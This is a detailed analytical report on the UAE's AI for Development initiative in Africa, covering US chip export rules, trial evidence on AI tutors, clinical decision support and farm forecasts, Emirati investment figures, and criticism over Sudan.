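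Kenya has made more progress with Europe. In November 2026 it finished technical talks with the EU on letting personal data move freely between them, according to iAfrica's *EU and Kenya Agree AI Cooperation and Close Data Adequacy Talks*. Both sides still have to formally adopt the arrangement. They also agreed to explore a shared computing facility for Kenyan start-ups and researchers, but announced no funding or dates.

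Insurers at the ADEX forum were more optimistic. Navid Shahidinejad of MSIG USA said that data-centre markets in the United States and Europe were becoming saturated, with limits on power, water and land, while some African countries had surplus power and available land. If that is right, an African country with spare electricity could sell computing to foreign firms without needing many local customers, because a company can train an AI model thousands of kilometres from its users.

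That may happen in some places, but Kenya's experience supports the Afreximbank director's view. Underwriters mostly see projects whose backers are already looking for finance, so they can judge demand for loans better than demand for computing. Political risk insurance could have protected a lender if Kenya had broken a promise to pay for capacity, but Kenya would not make one. Microsoft has meanwhile kept investing where it already has data centres. In April 2026 it announced $329 million to expand its cloud services in South Africa, Semafor reported.

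### US licences for advanced chips

G42 also depends on the US government, which controls exports of the advanced American chips that most large AI systems use. In November 2025, the month the UAE announced AI for Development, it authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to the U.S. Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. If each chip needs about two kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 35,000 of them would use about 70 megawatts, which is less than the planned first phase at Olkaria.

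In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency in charge of these exports, eased the rules for G42 by moving the UAE into a more favourable group of countries. BIS (2026) said that the Emirati government and approved companies could now receive advanced chips without a licence. According to the law firm Steptoe, the only approved companies are G42 and its cloud computing business, Core42, and their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless the agency acts. Another law firm, Akin Gump, says they can keep it by becoming "U.S. companies" or by applying to remain on the list.

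This route covers chips for G42's own data centres in the UAE. It would not cover a sale to an African ministry, because the final recipient and every end user must have approval.

US restrictions on shipping advanced chips to Africa depend mainly on the destination country and the customer. Until November 2026, the United States required licences for shipments to about 40 countries, and for those to companies based in China and other restricted countries wherever they operated, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Kenya does not appear to be among the 40, and the restriction on Chinese companies does not cover a company based in the UAE. G42 could therefore probably equip a Kenyan data centre without a licence, though any conditions on its own chip purchases might limit where it can send the chips.

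New rules took effect on 19 November 2026, the day after the ADEX forum. They add five countries, none of them in Africa, to the list of those that need licences. They also require a licence for shipments to the UAE, except for transactions that involve only preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rules remove one source of uncertainty for a project in Kenya by formally abolishing the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences worldwide but the government never enforced.

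The new rules could also affect data centres anywhere in Africa, because a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those chips would use roughly one megawatt, or about 1 per cent of the first phase at Olkaria. BIS (2026) says the restriction is meant to stop companies from getting round existing export restrictions by renting chips in other countries.

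An operator in Nairobi would therefore have to find out who owns its larger customers. Suppose it rents 500 H100 chips to a Chinese phone maker's Kenyan subsidiary, and the subsidiary later asks for 500 more. Renting it the second 500 would take it over the limit, even if the chips were already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a change in who uses installed chips can require a new US authorisation.

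The restriction would also complicate sharing a data centre across the region. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Central African Republic, Eritrea and Libya among the embargoed countries. A shared data centre in East Africa could serve a Congolese bank that needs a few dozen chips, but a much larger Congolese customer would need US permission. Few companies there are likely to reach the limit soon.

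G42 could also serve African governments from the UAE, without sending any chips to Africa. The 2024 plan included cloud services from the UAE for Kenya while the companies built the Olkaria data centre. A ministry could start sooner and would not need a power station nearby. But its data would leave the country, and a rule like Nigeria's would forbid that for payment records.

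## Education, healthcare and agriculture: the plans and the trial evidence

Officials regularly mention schools, clinics and farms when they describe AI for Development, but as of early December 2026, no school, clinic or farm project financed by the initiative appears to be public. The best evidence of what such projects could achieve comes from trials in Sierra Leone, Nigeria and Kenya, which the initiative did not fund.

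### What the UAE says it will finance

Sultan Al Shamsi, the assistant foreign minister, gave The Standard the most detailed list in February 2026:

- **Education:** digital learning platforms, AI tools for teachers and systems for training workers
- **Healthcare:** AI-assisted diagnosis, analysis of health-system data and more efficient delivery of services
- **Agriculture:** predictions from farm data, better-organised supply chains and precision farming, which means giving each part of a field only the water or fertiliser it needs

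Al Shamsi said that some education projects could serve several countries with similar conditions. He did not name any schools, hospitals, crops or suppliers, or set a target for how many people the projects should reach.

The most specific product discussed at the November forum was a tool that looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Khaleej Times reported that Shadab Khan of ADIA Lab, an Abu Dhabi research institute, said the tool had cut radiologists' workload by 80 per cent over two years without missing any scans that showed disease. The test was a "shadow deployment", in which software normally runs alongside doctors without affecting their decisions, so the 80 per cent is probably an estimate of the work it could save. Khan also said his team had checked the tool on more than 70,000 images from people of African origin, and that it could run inside a hospital on hardware costing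 as little as $200. Nobody at the forum is reported to have said that ADEX would finance it.

### AI tutors in Sierra Leone and Nigeria

From October to December 2025, Google and Fab AI, an education organisation, tested the Gemini chatbot in maths lessons in Port Loko, a district of Sierra Leone. The trial enrolled 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older, in 48 classes at 12 government-supported schools. According to Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), the researchers randomly chose half the classes in each school and grade to use the chatbot, while the others had ordinary lessons.

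The chosen classes used Gemini in two of their four weekly maths periods for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic and gave the pupils a first question to type. The pupils then worked in pairs on a shared tablet or computer, with one typing and the other taking notes, before the whole class discussed what it had learned. The researchers used a version of Gemini that leads pupils towards an answer. About 76 per cent of its messages were guiding questions, and 2 per cent gave a solution directly.

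An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, tested the pupils before and after. The Gemini classes finished 0.258 standard deviations ahead, after the researchers allowed for differences in starting scores. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and researchers use it to compare results from tests with different scales:

Effect = (average score with the programme − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

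On a test with an average score of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, an effect of 0.258 standard deviations would add about 2.6 points. That would move a pupil from the middle of a group of 100 to ahead of about 60 of them. The trial's margin of error was wide, ranging from 0.3 to 4.9 points on the same scale.

Google also describes the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress, but the pupils did not cover more than a year of the maths curriculum in eight weeks. The figure in years sounds much larger than 2.6 points because pupils in poorer countries learn little in an ordinary school year. *Five recent AI tutoring studies*, an article on the forum LessWrong, traces such conversions to a World Bank estimate that literacy improves by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year. Dividing the gain of 0.258 standard deviations by those figures gives Google's range.

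The benefits were also uneven. A pupil who started one standard deviation above average gained an estimated 0.45, while one who started one standard deviation below gained only about 0.06. Grade 8 classes improved by about 0.35, but grade 7 classes did slightly worse than those without Gemini. Without the adjustment for starting scores, the overall effect was 0.216 and no longer statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain it. The adjustment was reasonable because the Gemini classes had started slightly behind, but the result still needs to be repeated in more schools. Google gives no cost per pupil.

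An earlier trial in Nigeria does have a cost figure. In June and July 2024, pupils aged about 15 at nine state schools in Benin City used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to practise English after school. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a World Bank study (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), assigned places by lottery among 1,328 pupils who wanted to take part. The 657 winners could attend twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks, while the others had no extra lessons. As in Sierra Leone, pupils worked in pairs and teachers supervised them.

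The winners scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the final test, which also included questions about AI and digital skills. Their gain in English, the main subject, was about 0.24. They also scored 0.21 higher on the school's end-of-year English exam, which covered far more than the sessions had. This makes it less likely that they had only learned to answer the researchers' questions.

The pilot cost about $48 per pupil, and De Simone and colleagues estimate that a full school year would cost $124. They chose schools that already had computer labs, so a school without one would need to spend more.

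The Nigerian trial had three main weaknesses:

- **Missing pupils.** About 36 per cent of the winners and 50 per cent of the others did not take the final test. The effect remained positive when the researchers allowed for this in several ways, but they could not know how the missing pupils would have scored.
- **One large school.** A single school supplied a third of the pupils in the programme. Without it, the overall effect falls from 0.31 to 0.16.
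- **Extra time.** The winners could have up to 18 more hours of supervised English. The researchers doubt that this explains the gain, because teaching in large groups usually has little effect, but they did not test the same sessions without a chatbot.

The World Bank's *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (2025) records that a separate team at the bank verified the study's calculations. This check rules out many arithmetic errors, but it cannot make up for the pupils missing from the data.

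De Simone and colleagues also predict that a full year of sessions would produce gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations. They assume that later sessions would help as much as the early ones did. A six-week trial cannot establish this, so a government should not plan on gains that large.

The Sierra Leone trial is better evidence that AI itself helps than the Nigerian one, because Gemini replaced part of the normal timetable instead of adding lessons, and 92 per cent of the pupils who took the first test also took the last. The Nigerian result is still encouraging because a different chatbot helped in a different subject. But stronger pupils gained more in both trials, so a ministry that wants to help those furthest behind would probably need to give them extra support.

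### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship but are not doctors. In February 2024 Penda introduced AI Consult, an AI tool that checks their work, and in January 2025 it introduced a redesigned version built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. When a clinical officer finishes a section of the patient's electronic record, the new version checks it and shows one of three colours. Green means it found no problem, and yellow offers advice that the officer can ignore. Red opens a warning that the officer has to read before continuing, but the officer still decides on treatment.

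In *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, the American broadcaster NPR describes how the tool helped one child. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until the tool showed a yellow alert about his fast heart rate. She listened to his heart, heard an unusual sound and sent him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

The first large study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult at 15 clinics. Independent doctors checked the records for mistakes. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, or about one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of their patients said they were not feeling better, against 4.3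 per cent of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, which both had an interest in a good result.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, stronger test, run between April and July 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients and counted how many had a treatment failure, such as death or symptoms that did not clear up, within 14 days.

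The tool again improved the clinicians' work. Expert reviewers were more likely to approve the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers who had it. But treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of those officers' patients, compared with 2.0 per cent of patients whose officers did not have the tool. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the effect was between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. The tool may therefore prevent a few failures, but a large benefit is unlikely.

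There are two good explanations for why better decisions did not clearly lead to healthier patients. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so there are few failures to prevent. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference. Clinicians also often disregarded the advice. In a sample of 1,000 red alerts, they followed it fully about a fifth of the time and not at all nearly a quarter of the time. Reviewers considered about 4 per cent of the alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, which is a good reason to leave the final decision to a person.

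The AI model cost four cents per patient. Agweyu and colleagues also found that antibiotic spending was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, which would more than cover this cost. At four cents each, 10 million visits would cost $400,000, excluding computers, training and the electronic records that the software needs to read.

Penda had used electronic records since 2017 and already audited its clinicians' work. A rural public clinic with paper files could not start using the same tool right away. It might eventually benefit more, since its staff may have more errors to correct, but neither study included such clinics. Some improvements may not need AI. Korom and colleagues report that simple automatic reminders, introduced alongside other quality improvements in 2019 and 2020, helped raise Penda's compliance with treatment guidelines from 40 per cent to over 90 per cent within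 a year.

### Forecasts and advice for farmers

For farmers, the best recent result comes from a trial of text-message weather forecasts in Kenya. A farmer who expects a dry spell can delay planting instead of losing the seed. The US forecasting company Tomorrow.io and its partners randomly assigned nearly 10,000 farmers in five regions to receive forecasts in one of three ways or not at all. Farmers who were sent both weekly and daily messages had average yields 12 per cent higher than those who received no forecasts. The messages cost $0.56 per farmer to send, according to Peters (2025), in *Tomorrow.io, TomorrowNow.org, and One Acre Fund Boost Kenyan Farmers' Yields by 12%*.

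Peters is Tomorrow.io's marketing director. The 12 per cent comes from the most successful of the three methods, and the highest of several results is more likely to be partly due to luck. The cost covers sending the messages but apparently not producing the forecasts, and it is unclear how much of the forecasting relied on AI.

A pilot by the same partners, with 5,022 farmers, found a smaller gain. DevelopmentAid's *The AI revolution boosting African farmers' harvests* reports that yields were 6.4 per cent higher on average, or 11 per cent when farmers hit by drought or floods were excluded. The lower figure is more useful to governments, because they pay for forecasts in large part to protect farmers from bad weather. A 6.4 per cent gain would add 64 kilograms to a normal maize harvest of one tonne.

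Trials elsewhere have had mixed results. The Innovation Commission (2025), a group based at the University of Chicago, describes an Indian trial in which some farmers learned that the growing season would be longer than they expected. They planted more land and spent 34 per cent more before the harvest. But farmers in the Indian state of Maharashtra who received weather and market information by text message did not change their behaviour. A forecast can help farmers only if it arrives before they make a decision and they have the money to act on it.

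Researchers know more about ordinary text messages with farming advice. In *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change*, Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues (2024) studied six such programmes in Kenya and Rwanda, which together reached over 128,000 farmers. The effects were modest, but the messages were cheap enough that they could still be good value, according to AgriFocus Africa's *Harnessing the benefits of digital agriculture for smallholder farmers in East Africa*. Deutschmann, Duru and Siegal found larger effects from a more expensive programme, One Acre Fund's full package of farm supply loans, crop insurance and training in western Kenya, which raised maize production by 26 per cent and profits by 16 per cent.

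An AI chatbot could go further than a standard text message by answering a farmer's own questions, but large African trials have not finished. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, a public trial registration, describes a test of the Farmer.Chat assistant in 600 Kenyan villages that will run until March 2027. Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo (2026), in *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, plan to study whether 1,680 maize-growing households in northern Nigeria make better decisions when AI advice explains how uncertain the return on fertiliser is. A smaller Kenyan pilot, described in J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders*, is due to end in January 2027. A government that borrowed for a farming chatbot today would do so before any of these studies had produced results.

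An African government may not need to borrow to provide farmers with weather forecasts. The Innovation Commission notes that technology companies and research institutes have made AI weather models freely available. Other organisations are already paying to distribute forecasts. OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* describes plans to deliver weather and crop-disease forecasts to 100 million farmers in Asia and East Africa over three years. PxD's *2025 annual impact report* sets a target of reaching more than 50 million farmers in India and Ethiopia. An Emirati supplier would need to offer a better service than these or reach farmers they miss.

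### What the projects needed besides software

| Project | People | Equipment | Local adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths lessons in Sierra Leone | Teachers with a day's training, one support worker per school | One device for every two pupils, internet, electricity | Questions that specified the pupils' grade and country |
| English sessions in Nigeria | Teachers with three days' training, attendance monitors | Computer labs, internet, electricity | National curriculum, local names and customs |
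| AI Consult in Kenya | Clinical officers, staff who encouraged its use | Computers, internet, electronic patient records | Kenyan treatment guidelines |
| Weather messages in Kenya | An organisation that farmers already knew | Mobile phones | Forecasts for the farmer's own area |

Support workers in Sierra Leone charged the tablets, fixed the internet connection and dealt with technical problems during lessons. Teachers in focus groups after the trial still complained mainly about unreliable internet and power. A ministry that bought the software for 1,000 schools without hiring similar staff might not get the same results.

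At Penda, an early version of AI Consult ran only when clinicians pressed a button, and they used it in about 60 per cent of visits. Penda then made it run automatically and spent time persuading staff to use it. Korom and colleagues found that the tool had a larger effect after this campaign began.

Language can also limit who benefits. One Sierra Leonean teacher described Gemini switching to Krio, the country's most widely spoken language, to explain a maths topic. But another said many pupils struggled to read the chatbot's messages and kept calling for help. A supplier would need to test its product in the languages pupils use, including with weak readers. The partners in the Kenyan weather trial were still working on local-language versions when they announced their results.

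A buyer's credit is an awkward way to finance these costs because it pays an Emirati supplier. The supplier could include tablets and initial training in its price, but the government would probably have to pay teachers, technicians and internet bills from its own budget. At the Nigerian estimate of $124 per pupil, tutoring 100,000 pupils for a year would cost $12.4 million, and much of that would recur every year. If the government financed the first year with a 15-year loan, it would still be repaying it long after those pupils had left school.

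### Checking projects from space

ADFD, ADEX's parent fund, has also arranged to use AI to monitor the projects it finances. In February 2026 it signed an agreement with Orbitworks, an Abu Dhabi satellite company, for dedicated capacity on a planned group of satellites called Altair. Orbitworks launched the first, Altair-1, in October. The agreement covers ADFD's projects worldwide, and Khaleej Times reported that nobody at the November forum announced a specific use in Africa. There is no public evidence that the $1 billion is paying for the agreement.

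Many satellites send their images to Earth before anyone analyses them. The files are large, and a satellite may have to wait until it passes over a ground station. Altair will do much of the analysis in orbit. For a school under construction, this would work roughly as follows:

1. ADFD sends the satellite the school's coordinates.
2. The satellite photographs the site each time it passes overhead in suitable conditions.
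3. Its computer lines up the new image with an older one and allows for differences in light and shadow.
4. Software looks for changes that matter, such as a new wall, or for a lack of change when builders should be at work.
5. The satellite sends ADFD a short alert, perhaps with a small part of the image, and staff decide whether to call the contractor or send an inspector.

Using software to check images of building work could save many journeys to remote sites. If a contractor reports that 10 kilometres of road are complete and the images show only six, ADFD could investigate before making the next payment. A cloud's shadow or a pile of sand can look like building work, so the software will make mistakes and someone still has to check its alerts.

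Similar images could help with floods and crops. Software can compare pictures from before and after a storm to find flooded roads and fields. But ordinary cameras cannot see through storm clouds, so flood monitoring often relies on radar satellites.

For crops, a common method uses the fact that healthy leaves absorb red light and strongly reflect near-infrared light, which people cannot see. Analysts combine the two in a vegetation index:

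Vegetation index = (near-infrared − red) ÷ (near-infrared + red)

If a healthy field reflects 50 per cent of near-infrared light and 8 per cent of red light, its vegetation index is 0.72. If drought changes those figures to 30 and 15 per cent, the index falls to 0.33. A ministry could use such a fall to decide where to send advisers, but it could not tell from the index alone whether the cause was drought, disease or an early harvest. The satellite needs a camera that records near-infrared light.

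Satellites are much less useful for judging whether a public service works. An image can show that a clinic has a roof, a finished road and perhaps cars parked outside, but it cannot show whether the clinic has medicines, whether a nurse came to work or whether the diagnosis was right. In Angola, a satellite could have shown that construction of the national data centre started late, but not how many of the 80 government services have moved onto its servers.

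Evaluating these projects takes records and people on site. In Sierra Leone, researchers used attendance records to find that 69 per cent of pupils in the Gemini classes had completed the requested 12 hours, and tests to measure what pupils had learned. In Nairobi, researchers followed up patients for two weeks. ADEX could require similar checks when it lends for a school or clinic system, but it does not appear to have published any such requirement.

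## Why the UAE is lending, and how the initiative was publicised

UAE officials say they expect to gain from investing in Africa. "It's good for Africa, and it's good for us," Saeed Al Hajeri, the minister of state, told reporters at the G20 summit, according to Black Enterprise's *UAE Announces $1B Investment In Africa ‘AI For Development Initiative’* (2025). Officials have given four main reasons for the UAE's interest: development, trade, customers for Emirati technology companies, and a reputation in AI.

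### The UAE's reasons

Mohamed Al Suwaidi, who heads ADFD, argued at the November 2026 forum that development has to speed up because technology now spreads faster. Steam engines took 80 years to reach lower-income countries, he said, and the internet took 20, but generative AI reached almost every economy in 16 months. The National reports that for him "the real test" is whether AI can help farmers produce more, communities manage scarce water and essential services run better. Outsiders cannot apply that test until ADEX names a project.

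The UAE has a large and growing trade with Africa to protect and expand. Al Hajeri put that trade at about $107 billion in 2024, up 28 per cent, or about $23 billion, from the year before, according to AT News' *G20*. This growth came before AI for Development.

Anwar Gargash, diplomatic adviser to the UAE's president, added a political reason. He wrote on X that engagement with Africa "should not pass through the European and Western gateway", according to Khaleej Times' *Africa beckons as UAE strengthens trade, investment and strategic partnerships* (2026). The UAE also wants some of the business to come to the Gulf. The National's *Uniting capital with purpose* (2025) expresses the hope of making the country "a natural home for African companies, funds and initiatives".

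At the forum, Al Suwaidi urged Emirati exporters and technology companies to explore African markets. Of the four reasons for lending, export promotion best fits how the loans work, because ADEX exists to finance Emirati exports.

Reputation is harder to measure. The version of the launch announcement that Media Update published linked the initiative to the UAE's goal of being "a global AI and development partner". Ghanem (2025), in *UAE announces $1bn initiative to expand AI infrastructure across Africa*, noted that the UAE came second in the world for AI capability in a study by TRG Datacenters, a Texas company that focuses on national supercomputing power. But having many powerful computers does not mean a country has software that suits, for example, a Ugandan ministry.

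Mansoor Al Mansoori of G42 told the forum that many partners can offer technology and finance, but that "what is rare is experience and execution". Angola's national cloud gives G42 a finished project to show other governments, and Namibia's technology minister has already been to see it.

### What the investment figures count

Officials and journalists quote very large totals for Emirati investment in Africa, but they don't all count the same thing. Suppose an Emirati company announces a $10 billion solar complex. It starts with a $1 billion first phase, for which it plans to provide $400 million and borrow the rest from African banks. By the end of the first year it has sent $100 million to Africa. The project would add $10 billion to a total of announced projects, $400 million to a total of planned Emirati investment in first phases, and $100 million to a total of money disbursed. The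 $10 billion may stay in the records even if the company later cancels the rest of the complex.

People often use the words for these stages interchangeably. Firstpost's *Africa has a new big investor* reported that Emirati companies announced $110 billion of African projects between 2019 and 2023, then said that $72 billion of this was "invested" in renewable energy, citing the Financial Times for the figure. In February 2026 Sheikh Shakhboot bin Nahyan, a minister of state, said that the UAE had "committed" more than $110 billion over the same five years (Ghanem, 2026, *UAE deepens Africa investment push with focus on renewables and logistics*). The amount and the years match, so the minister was probably citing the total for announced projects.

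Al Hajeri's figure of $118.6 billion for 2020 to 2024 may have a similar origin. He called it investment and said that the UAE was Africa's fourth-largest investor. The two statements are hard to reconcile with UN data on foreign direct investment (FDI), which is money that companies put into businesses abroad that they control or strongly influence. The *Fact Sheet* (2026) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, shows that Africa received about $279 billion of FDI from all countries between 2021 and 2024.

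If the UAE had supplied $118.6 billion of that, its share would have been over 40 per cent. But the fourth-largest investor can supply at most a quarter, because three others must each supply at least as much. Including 2020 would bring the share down to a quarter only if Africa had received more than twice as much that year as in 2024, the year with the highest total UNCTAD lists. Al Hajeri's figure could include loans and other money that FDI statistics leave out, or the ranking could cover a different period. The simplest explanation is that much of the $118.6 billion had been announced but not yet spent.

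*Gulf investment in Africa*, from the British research institute Chatham House, gives a figure of $59.4 billion invested over the last decade. That is half of Al Hajeri's total, for a period twice as long.

| Amount | Period | Description | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $107 billion | 2024 | Trade in both directions | Al Hajeri, in AT News |
| $110 billion | 2019–2023 | Projects announced | Firstpost |
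| More than $110 billion | 2019–2023 | Investments "committed" | Sheikh Shakhboot, in Ghanem |
| $118.6 billion | 2020–2024 | Investments | Al Hajeri, in AT News |
| Nearly $150 billion | Not stated | Investments | Gargash, in Khaleej Times |
| More than $168 billion | Since 2017 | Projects announced | Financial Times, in The Standard |
| $59.4 billion | Last decade | Money invested | Chatham House |

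A few huge projects can dominate the total value of announced investment. UNCTAD's *Regional trends Africa* (2026) lists a $34 billion renewable energy project in Mauritania among recent Emirati plans, and its tables record $34 billion of announcements for that country in 2023. All of West Africa received only $16.2 billion of foreign direct investment (FDI) that year. Companies from all countries announced about $569 billion of new projects across Africa between 2022 and 2025, while the continent received $270 billion of FDI. Some of the announced money will never arrive, and some will arrive later because large projects take years to build.

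An ADEX loan to an African government would not appear in the FDI figures, because the government borrows the money and owns what it buys. Adding the $1 billion to any of these totals would mix different kinds of finance.

### How large $1 billion is

For the UAE, $1 billion is a small sum. It is about 0.6 per cent of the value of the projects counted by the Financial Times and less than 2 per cent of Chatham House's figure for money invested. At the 2024 rate, the UAE and Africa trade that much in about three and a half days. The UAE has also promised more to single governments. *The Destabilising Role of the United Arab Emirates in African Conflicts* (Kurtz, Lacher and Roll, 2026) reports that the UAE promised Chad's president a $1.5 billion loan during a visit in June 2023.

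The $1 billion is a large sum for the companies that would supply the AI systems. Presight earned about $319 million outside the UAE in 2025, so the full budget equals about three years of its foreign sales at that rate. iAfrica reports that foreign customers provided 38.5 per cent of the company's revenue that year, up from 23 per cent in 2024. Presight aims to increase its total revenue by 20 to 25 per cent a year until 2029, mainly through emerging markets.

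Starting from a 2025 total of $825 million, the company would need $165 million to $206 million of extra revenue in the first year of that growth. That would take roughly five or six new contracts if each brought in $100 million over three years, or about $33 million a year. ADEX could finance all of them and still have at least $400 million left.

ADEX's earlier loan to Angola has helped Presight grow abroad, but there is no public evidence that AI for Development has contributed to Presight's revenue.

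### Responses from Africa and from researchers

Named African ministers have said little in public about the $1 billion. According to Black Enterprise, Ghana's ICT minister told Reuters that the plan was "a game-changing opportunity", and South Africa's higher education minister said it could help close the continent's gap in technology skills. The article names neither minister, and no Reuters report with these remarks has been found. Ivorian minister Anne Désirée Ouloto praised her government's partnership with Presight, and Angolan minister Mário Oliveira praised his country's national cloud, but neither was commenting on AI for Development.

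Zachary Ochieng, a Kenyan commentator, is hopeful, but he argues in The Standard's *UAE and Africa partnership must move beyond investment pledges* that a commitment is only a start, because someone still has to secure land, permits and finance. He would judge Emirati investment by whether it provides jobs and skills and lets local suppliers compete for contracts. He also expects African governments to write realistic, measurable outcomes into their agreements. By these criteria, it is too early to call AI for Development a success.

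The best argument for accepting Emirati money is that other sources are shrinking. Chatham House says that US development assistance fell by 90 per cent in 2025 and that Chinese lending has declined significantly, while Africa needs another $150 billion a year for infrastructure. Gulf finance also tends to arrive faster and with fewer conditions. Uganda gave an Emirati company a $4 billion refinery project after abandoning a slower American bid.

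Business travel is easier too. Semafor's *The UAE is outpacing the US as Africa's investment partner* reports that Europe and the United States have meanwhile made visas harder to get. It quotes Ali Abulhasan, who runs the Saudi-based payments company Tap Payments, as saying that "a lot of investment bridging between African countries is happening from the UAE".

Jean-Loup Samaan, who studies the Gulf states at the National University of Singapore, told the French broadcaster RFI that Emirati investment in Africa goes well beyond aid and "creates relationships of dependency". He was responding to a Financial Times investigation that called the UAE's strategy there "imperialist", a term the UAE rejects. allAfrica (2026) reports that Samaan also found the term "somewhat too strong", because African countries are not subordinate states in an Emirati empire. But he said it was fair to ask whether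 Abu Dhabi's economic approach is predatory, as people ask about China and the United States.

Husam Mahjoub goes further in the Transnational Institute's *The emerging sub-imperial role of the United Arab Emirates in Africa*, arguing that the UAE has used its wealth and alliances to become a "sub-imperialist power". African Business' *UAE's Africa push prompts cautious optimism* (2025) quotes him as saying that Emirati green projects must put local energy needs before trade in carbon credits, which companies buy to offset their emissions.

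Samaan and Mahjoub discuss ports, mines and energy more than software, but their concern about dependence also applies to AI, because a government can come to rely on one supplier for its computer systems while owing money to the supplier's home country. Chatham House argues that African governments can bargain for better terms, citing Morocco, which has tied Gulf investment in renewable energy to local manufacturing. Governments with heavy debts and little infrastructure find it harder to make such demands.

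### The war in Sudan

Some critics argue that the UAE's spending in Africa also protects it from criticism over the war in Sudan. Sudan's army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since 2023. The war has killed at least 59,000 people and displaced about 13 million. UN investigators and human rights groups have linked the UAE to the RSF, but the UAE denies arming either side.

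In the most recent public UN findings, from September 2026, the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission for Sudan reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that an international network had supplied the RSF with weapons, training and foreign fighters. According to Africanews' *Transnational network fuelling war in Sudan, UN report claims* (2026), the mission said that people and entities based in or linked to the UAE "played a significant role" in networks that recruited, paid and transported foreign military contractors. This wording does not amount to a finding that the Emirati government ran the networks.

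In a separate, confidential investigation, the UN Panel of Experts on Sudan established "conclusively" that Global Security Services Group, a private Emirati firm, hired Colombian mercenaries who fought for the RSF, according to Bloomberg's *UAE Backed Colombian Mercenaries Fighting in Sudan, UN Finds*. The mercenaries travelled through a UAE-linked base in Somalia and helped capture El Fasher, a city in Darfur where the UN found that about 6,000 people died in three days.

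*From Bogotá to El Fasher* (Shea, 2026), a Human Rights Watch investigation, also found that the company had hired hundreds of Colombians since 2024, and that private contractors were in El Fasher when the RSF took it in October 2025. Several investigations therefore agree about the company, but the public evidence is less clear about who in the Emirati state approved its work.

The UAE's foreign ministry told Bloomberg that the country "has not provided arms or any kind of military support" in Sudan. It also said that Emirati authorities had investigated the allegations against the company and given the panel their findings. In September, the UAE's mission in Geneva said it had dealt with the UN investigators in a "transparent and substantive manner", according to The National's *UN report finds Sudanese Armed Forces used foreign-supplied drones in attacks* (2026).

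The UN mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the army had used foreign-supplied drones to attack civilian sites, including a market, and that these attacks may amount to war crimes. Its findings about who supplied the army are still preliminary.

Kurtz and colleagues provide the best evidence that money has bought the UAE influence. They say the UAE spends large sums in countries on the RSF's supply routes, such as Chad, and that until recently it faced almost no political consequences for its interventions. Not every recipient has cooperated. Egypt has a $24 billion Emirati property development, according to UNCTAD, but it temporarily closed its airspace to Emirati supply flights bound for the RSF.

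The case against AI for Development in particular is much weaker. The UAE announced the initiative the month after El Fasher fell, when criticism was intense, but it had been investing in African ports for well over a decade. The countries G42 named at the forum also don't match the supply routes well. Kurtz and colleagues mention stopovers in Uganda, but not in Angola, Togo or Côte d'Ivoire. No borrower is known to have changed its position on Sudan in return for an AI loan. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing how governments speak and vote on Sudan before and after they borrow.

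### The "AI Powers Africa" campaign

Global Advisors Communications, a public relations firm in the UAE, publicised the initiative through a campaign called "AI Powers Africa". The firm says it reached audiences in more than 17 African countries in under 90 days by working with local media. The campaign received two PRNEWS Platinum Awards in New York on 6 October 2026, for best campaign of the year and best technology campaign.

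The Standard's 22 October article was mostly about these awards. It named no project, borrower or lender and quoted only Shady Gohary, the firm's chief executive. iAfrica's *AI for Africa's Development Initiative Wins Campaign of the Year* has the same quotation and much of the same wording, so both articles probably came from one press release.

The awards are for publicity, so the campaign's reaching 17 countries doesn't mean that any government there signed a loan. "Reached" is also a loose term, because it could include a country where a newspaper put an article on its website and few people read it. The two articles don't give audience numbers, the campaign's cost or the client's name.

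The firm's account of a different campaign shows how it measures success. MEPRA's *Global Advisors delivers high impact awareness campaign in the UAE* lists about 191.6 million "potential impressions", more than 212 pieces of media coverage and 98 per cent positive sentiment. Potential impressions usually count everyone who could have seen a message, including people who scrolled past it or never opened the page. Positive sentiment measures how favourable the coverage was, so a reprinted press release will normally score well.

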